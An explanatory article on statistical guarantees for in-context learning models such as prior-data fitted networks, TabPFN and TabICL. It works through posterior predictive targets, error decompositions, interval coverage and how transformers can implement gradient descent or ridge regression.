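# Statistical guarantees for inference done by in-context learning models

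## How a fixed network draws inferences from the data in its prompt

In in-context learning, a trained neural network adapts to a new problem using examples in its input, without changing its weights (the numerical parameters set during training). It became widely known through large language models such as GPT-3, which could translate a French word when given a few example translations. Researchers have since trained networks to do statistical work in this way. A user supplies a table of past cases, and the network predicts outcomes for new cases without any fitting step.

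A network used this way does the job of a regression or another classical method, so the usual statistical questions apply to it, such as how often its intervals contain the true value. A statistician can often answer these questions for a classical method from its formula, but a trained network's procedure comes from training, so there is no written formula to work from.

### A prompt with three observations

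Suppose the data are three (x, y) pairs, (1, 2.1), (2, 3.9) and (3, 6.2), and the user wants to predict y at x = 4. The network takes the sequence 1, 2.1, 2, 3.9, 3, 6.2, 4 as input and outputs a prediction near 8. If the three y values are −1.0, −2.1 and −2.9 instead, the same network outputs a prediction near −4. Its weights are the same in both runs, and the predictions differ only because of the context, which is the set of examples in the input that serves as the dataset.

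An estimator is a rule that turns data into a guess at an unknown quantity. For example, fitting a line through the origin by least squares gives a slope of 2.04 here and a prediction of 8.14. The trained network is also an estimator. Its rule is an implicit procedure, meaning a map from datasets to predictions that exists only as the combined effect of the weights.

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, trained such a network from scratch. It was a transformer, the architecture behind language models, with 9.5 million weights. The training prompts were like the one above, with 20-dimensional inputs, no noise, and a new random linear function in each prompt. On unseen functions, the network's squared error divided by the dimension was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. Least squares, which is optimal for this problem, reaches zero error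 after 20 examples. Memorizing the training functions cannot explain the network's accuracy, because even the best match among the 32 million used in training would leave an error of about 0.2.

### The training loop

The network learns the procedure by training on simulated tasks. Each task is one data-generating distribution, for instance one with a particular slope and amount of noise. Tasks are drawn from the task distribution, also called the training prior. In *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021) generalized the training loop and named the resulting models prior-data fitted networks (PFNs).

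1. Draw a task from the training prior.
2. Draw a dataset from that task.
3. Hide one of the outcomes.
4. Give the network the remaining pairs as context and the input of the hidden outcome as the query, and compute its prediction.
5. Score the prediction against the hidden outcome with a loss function, and adjust the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

In practice, each training round uses a batch of datasets and often hides several outcomes in each. Garg and colleagues ran 500,000 rounds with 64 prompts per round. The training prior and the loss function are enough to determine what a perfect network would compute, although no step is explicitly programmed to use Bayes' theorem, least squares or any other method.

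### Why the target is a Bayesian prediction

In Bayesian statistics a prior is a probability distribution over the possible tasks before any data arrive. The posterior is the same distribution after an update on the dataset D, which shifts weight towards tasks that make D likely. Averaging the predictions of all tasks with these updated weights gives the posterior predictive distribution (PPD):

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, t) p(t | D) dt

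Here t is the task, x the query and y the outcome.

Now let the network output a probability distribution q, and let the loss be −log q(y), the negative logarithm of the probability that q gave to the outcome that occurred. Consider all simulated rounds with the same context D and the same query x. Across those rounds the hidden outcome follows p(y | x, D), because the simulator drew the task first and the data from it. The average loss over them is therefore

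−Σ p(y | x, D) log q(y) = H(p) + KL(p, q)

The entropy H(p) does not depend on the network. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p, q) is never negative and equals zero only if q is the PPD. Müller and colleagues derived the training target this way. Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues prove in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) that no other predictor attains the minimum.

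With squared error, the loss that Garg and colleagues used, the network outputs a single number a, and the average loss is

E((y − a)² | x, D) = Var(y | x, D) + (E(y | x, D) − a)²

The choice of a does not affect the variance, so the best a is the mean of the PPD. If the noise has mean zero, this mean is also the posterior mean of the regression function at x. A network trained with this loss returns a point estimate with no measure of spread.

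If the simulator draws slopes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the posterior for the slope given the three-observation prompt is normal with mean 2.0 and standard deviation 0.13. The ideal output under squared error is 8.0, slightly below the least-squares prediction of 8.14 because the prior pulls the slope towards zero. The ideal output under log loss is a normal distribution centred on 8.0 with a standard deviation of 0.73. A real network only approximates these answers, and they are optimal only on average over tasks from the training prior.

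### Seven heads in ten tosses

For example, each task could be a coin whose probability of heads, θ, is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The context is ten tosses with 7 heads, and the query is the eleventh toss. The posterior density of θ is proportional to θ⁷(1 − θ)³, which is a beta distribution with parameters 8 and 4 and mean 8/12. The predictive probability of heads is therefore about 0.667, slightly less than the observed share of 0.7.

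A network can learn to output this number without evaluating an integral. Among the simulated coins that gave 7 heads in ten tosses, the eleventh toss comes up heads two times in three, and training with log loss moves the network's output towards that frequency. If the developer had instead trained on nearly fair coins, with θ drawn from a Beta(50, 50) distribution, the same ten tosses would give 57/110, or about 0.52. A user who knows only the prompt therefore cannot tell which answer to expect.

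This division of labour is called amortized inference. The developer trains the network once, and each new dataset then needs only one pass through it. Conventional Bayesian software starts over with every dataset, often using Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which explores the posterior by a long random walk. Müller and colleagues compared the two approaches on Gaussian processes (a flexible family of random functions) with unknown settings. Their PFN was 1,000 to 8,000 times faster than MCMC and more than 200 times faster than a common shortcut, and it also came closer to the true PPD. The method requires only that the developer can sample from the prior.

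A PFN outputs predictions directly, without producing the posterior. In *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference in Context?*, Reuter, Rudner and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to return posterior distributions for the parameters of common statistical models.

### TabPFN and TabICL: the prior is a program

The most widely used PFNs are tabular foundation models, large pretrained networks that predict on new tables in context. TabPFN, from the company Prior Labs, was at first limited to 1,000 rows and 100 columns. The current version, described in *TabPFN-3.5* (Prior Labs, 2026), came out in September 2026. It has 220 million weights and takes up to a million rows and 6,000 columns. For a numerical outcome, it returns a probability for each of a fixed set of bins, in effect a histogram of the PPD.

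TabICL comes from the French research institute Inria. The current version, *TabICLv2* (Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), has about 28 million weights. For numerical outcomes, it predicts 999 quantiles. Its training loss is lowest at the true quantiles, so its target is still the posterior predictive distribution (PPD), expressed as quantiles.

The ranking of these models changes quickly. Prior Labs reported that TabPFN-3.5 ranked first on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets. Two months later, Kong (2026) reported in *Mitra-v2* that Amazon's model ranked first among single models there. TabArena measures prediction error, so its rankings don't show how far a model's intervals can be trusted.

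These systems are useful for studying guarantees because their training prior is a computer program. The TabICLv2 simulator first draws general properties of a table, such as its size and the number of numerical and categorical columns. It then draws a random directed graph in which each node computes a random function of its parents, drawn from eight families that include linear maps, tree ensembles and Gaussian processes. The simulator passes random values through the graph and reads the table's columns off randomly chosen nodes. Part of each node stays hidden, which supplies the noise.

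Qu and colleagues trained on about 35 million such datasets, which took roughly 24.5 days per model on one high-end graphics processor. They discarded datasets on which a simple tree-based model predicted no better than a constant guess, along with graphs in which the features had no connection to the outcome. In the first stage of training, these filters removed about 35% of classification datasets and 25% of regression datasets. The prior therefore favours tables whose features predict the outcome, a substantive assumption that a user might not suspect.

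Qu and colleagues designed this prior mainly for diversity, mostly without experimental feedback, and not to describe medicine, credit or any other field. Anyone can run the TabICLv2 simulator, but there is no usable formula for the probability it gives to a particular kind of table. The simulator behind TabPFNv2 is not public. These limitations matter for all of the models' uncertainty estimates because, as *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) points out, those estimates are tightly linked to the designed prior.

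### Language models: the prior is a property of text

Developers train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text, and the model gains the ability to learn from examples as a by-product. Any prior it has over tasks comes from that text, not from a simulator that someone could inspect, and nobody can list the tasks or their frequencies.

A post from the Stanford AI Lab offers one account of how such a prior could arise. Each document has a latent concept, a bundle of topic, format and relations between words, and predicting the next token well requires inferring that concept from the preceding text. Examples in a prompt would then serve as evidence about the concept they share. The post cites an experiment with 12 models of the GPT-3 era on 26 datasets, in which researchers replaced the correct answers in the examples with random ones.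 Performance fell only slightly. Random outcomes would ruin a regression, so these models seem to have used the examples largely to identify a mapping they had already learned. But the same post describes GPT-3 learning an arbitrary mapping from the prompt, with sports labelled as animals and vegetables as sports, which is very unlikely to have appeared in its training data. Experiments are needed to determine whether language models or PFNs behave as Bayesians.

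### Kinds of uncertainty and kinds of interval

A prediction can be uncertain because the outcome is noisy (aleatoric uncertainty) or because the task is unknown (epistemic uncertainty). More data would remove only the epistemic part. In the coin example, with heads counted as 1 and tails as 0, the variance of the eleventh toss is 0.222, of which 0.205 is aleatoric and 0.017 is epistemic, due to not knowing θ.

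A coin known to have θ = 2/3 would have the same predictive probability of 0.667 but no epistemic uncertainty, and the network's output would be the same in both cases. *Uncertainty Quantification for Prior-Data Fitted Networks using Martingale Posteriors* (Nagler and Rügamer, 2025) concludes that the PPD alone cannot separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. A PFN therefore provides no uncertainty estimate for a mean or a quantile, even though it outputs a distribution for the outcome.

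Statisticians use different intervals for these purposes. The table gives all three 95% intervals for the prompt with three observations, using the same simulator as before and a known noise level.

| Interval | What it should contain | Meaning of 95% | At x = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction interval | The next outcome | Probability that the next outcome falls inside, here under the PPD | 6.57 to 9.43 |
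| Credible interval | The height of the line | Posterior probability, given this dataset and the prior | 6.96 to 9.04 |
| Confidence interval | The height of the line | Share of repeated datasets from one fixed task in which the method's interval contains the true value | 7.10 to 9.19 |

More data would shrink the credible and confidence intervals towards zero width. The prediction interval would level off at about 0.98 on either side of the line, because more data does not reduce the noise in a single outcome. A PFN trained with log loss gives the prediction interval directly. Scientists estimating an effect usually want an interval for the line itself, which requires a further method.

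Probabilities are calibrated when they match observed frequencies, so that events with a stated probability of 70% happen 70% of the time. Coverage is the probability that an interval contains its target, and it is defined only once we specify what is random. The credible interval in the table has exactly 95% coverage on average over slopes drawn from the simulator. Its coverage is about 74% over repeated datasets from a single task with a slope of 10, a value the simulator would almost never produce.

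## Why a procedure stored in weights is hard to certify

Least squares for a line through the origin shows how much a statistician can learn from a written formula. The estimated slope b solves

Σ xᵢ(yᵢ − b xᵢ) = 0, so b = Σ xᵢyᵢ / Σ xᵢ²

Suppose the data follow yᵢ = βxᵢ + eᵢ, with independent errors of mean zero and standard deviation σ. Substituting this into the formula gives

b − β = Σ xᵢeᵢ / Σ xᵢ²

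The right-hand side has mean zero and standard deviation σ/√(Σ xᵢ²). For the prompt with three observations and σ = 0.5, this standard error is 0.5/√14, or 0.134. It does not depend on the true slope β, so with normal noise the 95% confidence interval has 95% coverage whether the slope is 2 or 10,000. A few lines of algebra therefore prove the coverage for infinitely many tasks.

A trained network has no equation to substitute into, so its user can only change the input and record the output. Simulation helps to some extent. One can fix the slope at 2, generate 10,000 datasets, run the network on each and count how often its interval contains the true value. But the count applies only to the slope, noise level and x values used in the simulation. Extending it to other tasks requires a theorem that limits how fast performance can change from one task to the next.

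### Where the usual proofs break down

**No estimating equation.** Many classical estimators solve an equation like the one above, which sets a sum over the observations to zero. Near the true value the equation is approximately linear, and the central limit theorem applies to the sum, which gives a standard error even for estimators with no explicit formula, such as logistic regression. Nobody has found such an equation for the output of a large pretrained network.

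General theorems about neural networks are not enough to certify a procedure stored in weights. Li and Yang (2026) point out in *Learning to Infer* that a generic network that reads a whole dataset as one long input may need a number of weights that grows exponentially with the sample size. They avoid this with an architecture that averages over observations, as classical estimators do, and prove its large-sample efficiency. Other researchers have constructed transformer weights that carry out least squares or gradient descent, but this does not show that training finds those weights.

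**An implicit prior.** Another route would be to study the ideal target, the PPD, and then show that the network is close to it. For the priors behind current tabular models, nobody can compute the target. MCMC needs the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed table under given simulator settings. Hülskamp and colleagues list what stands in the way:

- The simulator hides some nodes of its graph, and averaging over them has no closed form.
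- Turning numbers into categories makes the likelihood jump, and it can be zero for most settings.
- Some steps act on the whole table, such as the filter that discards unpredictable datasets, so the rows are no longer independent given the settings.
- The number of unknown settings changes with the graph.

The PPD is the best possible predictor, but real training searches within one architecture, uses finitely many simulated datasets and stops after a set number of steps. Nagler (2023) remarks in *Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks* that large PFNs never reach the optimum of their training objective.

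A user's table did not come from the simulator that generated the training data. *Fitting Bayesian stable isotope mixing models in under a second* (2026), which trains PFNs to estimate diet proportions, states that the minimizer of the log loss is the exact posterior for every dataset that the prior can produce. The loss does not constrain the network's output on any other dataset, so two networks with identical training losses could give different answers there.

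### A guarantee on average and a guarantee for one task

Even a perfectly trained network would have a weaker guarantee than least squares. Suppose the data are 10 observations from a normal distribution with unknown mean μ and variance 1, and the training prior draws μ from a standard normal distribution. Under squared error, the ideal network outputs the posterior mean, which is 10/11 times the sample mean. Its expected squared error for a fixed μ is the sum of a variance and a squared bias:

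(10/11)² × 1/10 + (μ/11)² = (10 + μ²)/121

Under the prior, μ² averages 1, so the average error is 11/121 = 1/11, and no estimator has a smaller average error. For a particular μ, the error may be higher or lower. The table compares the posterior mean and its 95% credible interval with the sample mean and its 95% confidence interval.

| True mean | Error of posterior mean | Error of sample mean | Coverage of credible interval | Coverage of confidence interval |
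|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the prior | 0.091 | 0.100 | 95% | 95% |
| μ = 0 | 0.083 | 0.100 | 96% | 95% |
| μ = 3 | 0.157 | 0.100 | 86% | 95% |

The posterior mean is the better estimator whenever μ lies within about 1.45 of zero, which happens in 85% of simulated tasks, and the worse one in the remaining 15%. Someone who trusts the prior may accept this trade-off. A regulator who wants 95% coverage for the particular drug under review would not, because an average over hypothetical drugs does not guarantee coverage for that drug.

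Imperfect training makes the difference larger. Suppose a network returns the posterior mean except when the sample mean exceeds 3 in absolute value, where its estimate is 0.5 too close to zero. Only about 0.4% of simulated datasets have such a sample mean, so the average squared error rises from 0.091 to 0.092, which a developer watching the training loss would hardly notice. But if the network keeps the same interval width, coverage at μ = 3 falls from 86% to about 63%.

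Li and Yang state that optimality under the task distribution does not automatically give a network trained on finitely many tasks the guarantees that statisticians expect at a fixed parameter value. To have those guarantees, the network must approximate its target more and more closely as the sample size grows.

### Prior, context and amortization error

Hülskamp and colleagues split the error of a deployed PFN into parts with different remedies. They compare its log loss with that of an oracle who knows each task exactly. Let λ be the share of real tasks that one could obtain by reweighting the training prior. Then

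excess loss = misfit + λ(amortization + context + transport) + (1 − λ) off-support

In the normal example, let the network now predict the eleventh observation.

*Context error* remains even for the exact PPD, because ten observations leave μ uncertain. Here it equals ½ log(12/11), or about 0.044. It depends on the prior and the amount of context, and improving the network does not reduce it.

*Amortization error* is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the PPD to the network's output on tasks from the training prior. It is the only term that training controls. It has three sources: the architecture may be unable to express the PPD, the number of simulated datasets is finite, and the optimizer may stop at a poor solution.

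*Prior error* covers the other three terms. The misfit term measures how far real tasks are from the closest task in the prior. (Hülskamp and colleagues call it coverage, but it is unrelated to the coverage of intervals.) If the observations had variance 2, no task in the example's prior would match them, and the misfit would be about 0.153. The transport term arises when the prior contains the real tasks but in the wrong proportions. If real means had a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, even the exact PPD would lose a further 0.011 per prediction. The transport term is negative when the tasks on which the network does well are more common in deployment than in the prior. The off-support term compares the network with the closest task in the prior, on tasks outside the prior. It can also be negative, because a network sometimes generalizes beyond its prior.

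Nobody has yet measured the prior-error terms for real PFNs, which would require knowing the distribution of real tasks. The experiments therefore concern amortization.

### How close do trained networks come to the PPD?

Hülskamp and colleagues replaced the simulator's outcome mechanism with a small neural network that has random weights and a simple likelihood, so that they could compute the target. In one version they kept the realistic features of the TabICL simulator. They trained PFNs from scratch on this prior and tested them on 512 tasks for each size of the outcome network, with contexts of 4 to 4,096 rows. The reference for each task came from 24 MCMC chains.

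The PFNs' average log loss was only slightly worse than that of the MCMC reference. This is more reassuring about the typical prediction than about individual ones. In the largest PFN, the 10% of inputs with the greatest divergence accounted for 60–66% of the total divergence at 64 rows and more than 80% at 1,024 rows and above. At 4,096 rows, the network diverged from the pooled reference 5.5 times as much as a single chain did. For over a third of inputs, its predicted probability lay outside the range of the 24 chains' predictions.

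An ordinary calibration check would not have detected this. With 64 or more rows, the calibration slope was within 0.03 of the ideal value of 1 for both the PFN and the reference, but errors in opposite directions can cancel in an aggregate measure like this. The reference also has errors, especially near the class boundary, so the comparison is more reliable overall than for any single input.

Without a computable reference, one can still train several networks by the same recipe, with different random seeds and simulated data, and see whether they agree. Averaging their predicted probabilities gives an ensemble, and an exact identity links its error to theirs:

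average error of the members = error of the ensemble + gain from averaging

The gain from averaging an ensemble's predictions is zero only if all members agree. Measuring it on simulated data doesn't require knowing the posterior predictive distribution (PPD), and it gives a lower bound on the members' average amortization error. The bound can be far too low, because networks that make the same mistake agree perfectly.

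Hülskamp and colleagues first trained small versions of TabICLv2. Over the range of training-set sizes they tried, the error due to finite simulated data fell 30- to 50-fold. But beyond about 10,000 simulated datasets, the share of real test cases on which two networks predicted different classes fell only from 9.1% to 7.6%. Enlarging the network from 1.5 million to 9 million weights reduced the share from 7.5% to 5.9%. Someone who downloads a model therefore gets one of several procedures that the same training recipe could have produced.

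They then trained eight full-size networks, using 27.5% of the official number of training steps. The median disagreement rate was about 1.0% on tables within the scope of the prior and 2.2% on tables that were larger than the training tables or had a temporal or grouped structure. That difference was not quite significant (p = 0.06), but a finer measure based on the predicted probabilities was about four times as high on the second group (p well below 0.001).

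Ensembles of the small networks improved the average log-probability of the true class by 1.7% to 3.1% at 1,000 rows. At full size the gain was about 0.8%, and it did not shrink over the three stages of training. The full-size ensemble beat its average member on all 38 classification and all 13 regression datasets of TabArena. Predicting with all eight members takes eight times the compute of a single member, but four members already gave about 85% of the gain. Ensembling removes only the part of the error on which the members differ.

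### A PFN as a tuned but untrained predictor

Nagler takes a different approach that does not require the network to be close to any PPD. Under this interpretation, a PFN's weights are tuning parameters that the developer chose by simulation, and the prior is just the collection of tasks on which the developer wanted the network to perform well.

A window smoother is a simple model of a procedure fixed by pretraining. It estimates the probability of a class at a point x as that class's share of the observations within distance h of x. Pretraining would choose the h that works best on simulated datasets. A larger dataset then puts more observations inside the window and makes the estimate less variable, but h stays the same, so the bias from averaging over the window remains.

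For a general PFN, let q(D) be the predicted probability from a dataset D of n rows, and p₀ the true probability. The error splits as

q(D) − p₀ = [q(D) − E q(D)] + [E q(D) − p₀]

where E denotes the average over repeated datasets from one fixed task. The first bracket is random variation and the second is bias.

The variation vanishes as n grows if no single row affects the prediction too much. Suppose that replacing one row changes the prediction by at most L/n^α, for some constant L and some α above ½. Nagler proves that the variation then shrinks at least as fast as n^(½ − α). A one-layer transformer with bounded inputs satisfies the condition with α = 1, because its attention mechanism averages the rows with weights that sum to one, and each row's weight is of order 1/n. Its variation therefore falls like 1/√n, whatever parameters training produced. This guarantee holds for each fixed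 task and does not depend on the prior.

There is no comparable result for the bias. Nagler shows that a predictor whose bias vanishes over a rich class of tasks must be local, meaning that in large samples only rows close to x affect the prediction. Transformer attention gives similar rows more weight, but distant rows keep some influence however large the dataset, so one should not expect the bias to vanish.

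A simulation with the first version of TabPFN matched this account. Nagler generated 500 datasets with five features and a known wave-shaped class probability. The variance fell in proportion to 1/n. The squared bias fell until about 1,000 rows, close to the largest size used in training, and then levelled off. When Nagler gave the network only the nearest neighbours of each query, the bias kept falling, though the variance was slightly higher.

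Persistent bias makes an interval less trustworthy as data are added, even though the prediction becomes more accurate. Suppose a predicted probability has a fixed bias of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.5/√n, and an analyst builds a 95% interval from the standard deviation alone. The interval has about 93% coverage at 100 rows, 48% at 2,500 and 2% at 10,000.

Newer models train on much larger tables, which should postpone the levelling-off. One of them, TabICLv2, also rescales its attention by a learned function of the logarithm of the context length, whereas Nagler's theorem assumes that attention matrices stay fixed as n grows. Sharper attention on large tables could reduce the bias, but it could also let single rows keep more influence, so the variance guarantee does not automatically carry over.

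### What generalization bounds over tasks promise

A separate line of theory concerns how well performance on the training tasks carries over to new ones. *Transformers as Algorithms* (Li, Ildiz and colleagues, 2023) gives an early result for training on T tasks with n examples each. It assumes that the effect of changing one example on the expected loss shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of examples in the prompt. The trained network's average loss on those T tasks then exceeds the best achievable by its architecture by at most order 1/√(nT), up to logarithmic factors.

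Although the bound has an encouraging rate, the constant in the stability theorem for transformers grows exponentially with the number of layers. For 12 layers and a moderate setting of the theorem's attention-size parameter (Γ = 1), the constant exceeds a billion, while the loss lies between 0 and 1. The bound therefore describes how error scales but does not certify any actual network of that depth.

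In the analysis, the additional error on new tasks from the same distribution falls only as the number of training tasks, T, grows. More examples per task do not help, because they add no information about tasks that training never included. The experiments also showed that, with few training tasks, errors were larger on new tasks farther from those in training.

Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, use the Bayesian target directly. Under squared error they split the average risk into a Bayes gap, the mean squared distance between the network and the posterior mean, and the posterior variance, which does not depend on the network. The Bayes gap plays the part of amortization error and the posterior variance that of context error. For a simplified transformer that gives every example equal attention, with N training prompts of length p and m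 learned features, the expected Bayes gap is at most of order

m^(−2a/d) + m/(pN) + 1/N

again up to logarithmic factors. Here d is the number of input features plus one, and a, at most 1, describes how smoothly the posterior mean depends on the data. The first term reflects the limits of the architecture and the other two the finite training data.

With the best choice of m, the first two terms shrink like (pN)^(−2a/(d + 2a)). With 20 features and a = 1, the exponent is −2/23, so halving that part of the bound takes about 2,900 times as much training data. Results in practice may be better than this worst case. In small experiments with a standard transformer, a curve fitted to p and N jointly explained 91% of the variation in the Bayes gap, while curves fitted to either one alone explained 3% or less. Wakayama and Suzuki interpret this as support for the form of the bound but not for its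 exact exponents.

They also show that when training mixes several types of task, such as linear and nonlinear regression, the posterior concentrates on the right type exponentially fast as examples accumulate. The average posterior variance then comes close to, or falls below, the minimax risk for that type, which is the smallest worst-case error any estimator can achieve. This result about an average is still weaker than a guarantee for one task. In the normal example, the posterior variance is 1/11, below the minimax risk of 1/10 for an unrestricted mean, yet the posterior mean has a mean squared error of 0.157 at μ = 3. Another result bounds the change in the Bayes gap when inputs in deployment follow a different distribution from those in training. The bound is proportional to the distance between the two distributions of prompts.

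A bound on the average Bayes gap limits how many tasks can have a large gap. If the average is at most 0.001, then at most 1% of tasks can have a gap above 0.1, because the gap is never negative. But the bound does not show which tasks those are, and the calculation holds only for tasks drawn from the training prior. An analyst with one dataset therefore cannot use the bound to tell whether the network is reliable on that dataset.

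Li and Yang's newer theory comes closer to classical guarantees while keeping the same division. They prove that their architecture contains networks with good properties at fixed parameter values, but their guarantee for a trained network concerns a new task drawn from the task distribution. The number of training tasks required for this guarantee grows polynomially with the sample size, a large improvement on exponential growth.

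Exact error formulas, as opposed to upper bounds, are available for far simpler systems. Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Statistics*, cite recent work that derives them for a single layer of linear attention, which predicts by applying a learned linear transformation to one summary of the prompt. Beyond that case, they say that precisely analyzing errors on familiar and new tasks is still largely an open problem, even for simplified architectures.

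## Reading the procedure out of the network

If someone could read the implicit procedure out of the weights and write it down as a formula, classical analysis would apply again. Take ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty λ on large slopes. For a line through the origin it gives

b = Σ xᵢyᵢ / (Σ xᵢ² + λ)

In the prompt with three observations, Σ xᵢyᵢ = 28.5 and Σ xᵢ² = 14. With λ = 0.25, the noise variance divided by the prior variance, the formula gives a slope of 2.0, which is the posterior mean found earlier. Substituting yᵢ = βxᵢ + eᵢ shows that this estimate has a bias of −0.018β and a standard deviation of 0.131. The bias and standard deviation determine the coverage of the credible interval for every β, including the 74% at a slope of 10. Anyone who knew that a network computed this formula could calculate the network's coverage the same way, without simulations.

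Researchers have made three claims about transformers and algorithms, and each needs its own kind of evidence:

- **A transformer can represent the algorithm.** Some setting of the weights carries it out. A mathematical construction proves this.
- **Training finds the algorithm.** Optimization from a random start arrives at weights that compute it. This takes training experiments or a theorem about optimization.
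- **A given model uses the algorithm.** The network someone has downloaded computes it on the inputs that matter. This takes an examination of that network.

A user who wants to analyse a particular model needs evidence that this model uses the algorithm.

### One attention layer as one step of gradient descent

Gradient descent fits a model by repeatedly moving its parameters in the direction that lowers the error. For a slope w, let the error be L(w) = (1/2N) Σ(wxᵢ − yᵢ)². Starting from w = 0, one step with learning rate η gives

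w = (η/N) Σ xᵢyᵢ, so the prediction at x is (η/N) Σ yᵢ xᵢ x

An attention layer can compute exactly this sum. It represents each row of data as a vector, called a token, and multiplies each token by weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It then updates each token by adding up the values of all rows, weighting each value by how well that row's key matches the token's query. Standard transformers apply a softmax function to these weights to make them positive and sum to one, but linear attention omits this step.

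The construction comes from *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022). The context tokens are the pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), and the token to be predicted is (x, 0).

1. The key and query matrices keep x and discard y, so the match between row i and the new row is xᵢx.
2. The value matrix discards x and turns yᵢ into −yᵢ.
3. A final matrix multiplies the sum by η/N.
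4. The readout flips the sign of the new token's second entry.

With η = 0.2 and x = 4, the layer computes the following:

| Row | Match (4xᵢ) | Value (−yᵢ) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2.1) | 4 | −2.1 | −8.4 |
| (2, 3.9) | 8 | −3.9 | −31.2 |
| (3, 6.2) | 12 | −6.2 | −74.4 |

The products add up to −114. Multiplying by 0.2/3 and flipping the sign gives 7.6, the prediction of a line with slope 1.9. The layer also updates the context rows, whose y entries become the residuals 0.2, 0.1 and 0.5. A second identical layer fits these residuals and raises the prediction to 8.11, close to the least-squares value of 8.14.

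By the formula, the estimate after one layer has a bias of −0.067β and a standard deviation of 0.125. When the true slope is 2, a 95% interval built from the standard deviation alone contains it about 81% of the time. The formula also shows when the procedure fails. Each layer multiplies the difference between the estimate and the least-squares slope by 1 − ηΣxᵢ²/N, which is 0.067 here. Doubling every x and y leaves the least-squares slope unchanged but changes the factor to −2.73. The first layer then returns a slope of 7.6, and the second returns −13.2.

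Von Oswald and colleagues also tested whether training finds these weights. They trained a single linear attention layer on tasks with ten inputs and ten noiseless examples, and compared it with one well-tuned gradient step on 10,000 new tasks. The two methods made almost the same predictions, with almost the same sensitivity to the query. After a correction for an arbitrary scale factor, the trained weight matrices approximately matched the constructed ones, and averaging the two sets of weights gave a network with the same loss. When they scaled the inputs beyond the training range, the layer and gradient descent deteriorated together. The match in the weights is unusually strong evidence because it also covers untested inputs.

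The match with gradient descent weakened as the networks came closer to ordinary transformers. A model that applied one layer twice beat two plain gradient steps. Its behaviour fitted the variant GD++, which also transforms the inputs at each step so that the error surface curves more evenly. With five separate layers, von Oswald and colleagues had to tune a learning rate and a transformation parameter for every layer to reproduce the predictions, and averaging the weights now raised the loss. A single softmax layer did not match gradient descent at all. The researchers expected their findings to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

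### Ridge regression and the choice of a penalty

In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) compared the predictions of standard transformers with those of textbook methods. They tested their main network, which had 16 layers, on linear functions of eight inputs. When the data had no noise, the network agreed closely with least squares and much less with nearest neighbours or a single gradient step. With fewer than eight examples, many linear functions fit the data perfectly. The network's predictions then followed the function with the smallest coefficients, which least-squares software also conventionally chooses.

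The researchers then added noise with variance σ² and drew the coefficients from a normal prior with variance τ². They looked for the ridge penalty that best reproduced the network's predictions on prompts with too few examples to determine the function, where the penalty matters most. In every setting, the best match was σ²/τ², the penalty that makes ridge regression the posterior mean. The posterior mean minimizes the expected training loss, so the result shows that a large enough network can come close to the optimal predictor on a simple prior.

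Smaller networks behaved differently on the same noiseless training tasks. A one-layer network was closest to one step of gradient descent, though the fit was poor. Networks with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more were closest to least squares. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, emphasizes that the training distribution shapes the in-context algorithm. The depth experiment shows that the architecture shapes it too, so knowing the training prior is not enough to infer the procedure.

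Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers as Statisticians*, extended the constructions to logistic regression, the lasso (a penalized regression that sets many coefficients to zero) and other methods. For ridge regression they proved a bound that holds for every dataset within stated limits. A transformer with at most three attention heads per layer can come within ε of the ridge prediction if its number of layers is

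2κ log(B/2ε) + 1, with the first term rounded up

Here κ measures how unevenly the error surface curves, and B is the product of the bounds on the inputs and the coefficients. With κ = 10, B = 10 and ε = 0.1, the construction has 80 layers. Akyürek and colleagues' network came close to least squares with 16 layers, so trained networks probably use a more efficient method than one plain gradient step per layer. The construction also replaces softmax with a simpler function.

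Bai and colleagues mainly studied algorithm selection, in which one network applies different methods to different datasets. They constructed a transformer that fits ridge regression with several penalties to part of the context, measures each candidate's error on the remaining examples, and returns the prediction of the best one. In another construction, the network first computes a summary of the data, then uses it to select, for instance, between regression and classification.

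The experiment used noise with a standard deviation of either 0.1 or 0.5. With 20 examples, a single trained transformer came close to the optimal error at both levels and outperformed ridge regression with any fixed penalty. Networks trained at only one noise level did well at that level and worse at the other.

The trained network could produce this behaviour without running a validation step. An exact Bayesian predictor would average the two ridge predictions, weighting each by the posterior probability of its noise level. When one of these probabilities is close to 1, the average is nearly the same as the prediction that validation would select. Whether the network averages or selects matters for a standard error, because the formula for a fixed penalty omits the variation that comes from using the data to choose the penalty. Bai and colleagues remark that a statistician's toolkit includes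 inference and uncertainty quantification, which their work does not cover.

### What the kernel account covers

In July 2026, Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Adaptive Inference*, brought several of these ideas together under kernel ridge regression. A kernel k is a measure of similarity between two rows. Let K be the table of similarities among the context rows and k* the list of their similarities to the query. The prediction is

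k*ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ y

If the similarity of two inputs is simply their product, this reduces to ordinary ridge regression and gives 8.0 for the three-observation prompt.

Their Proposition 1 relates two models to kernel ridge regression. One is a varying-coefficient model, a regression whose coefficients depend on a further variable, such as a dose effect that changes with age. If the coefficients are a linear function of fixed features of age, fitting them with squared loss and a ridge penalty gives kernel ridge regression with a kernel that multiplies the similarity in dose by the similarity in age. The other is a single layer of linear attention with a linear readout, which also gives kernel ridge regression, with a kernel that depends on the attention weights.

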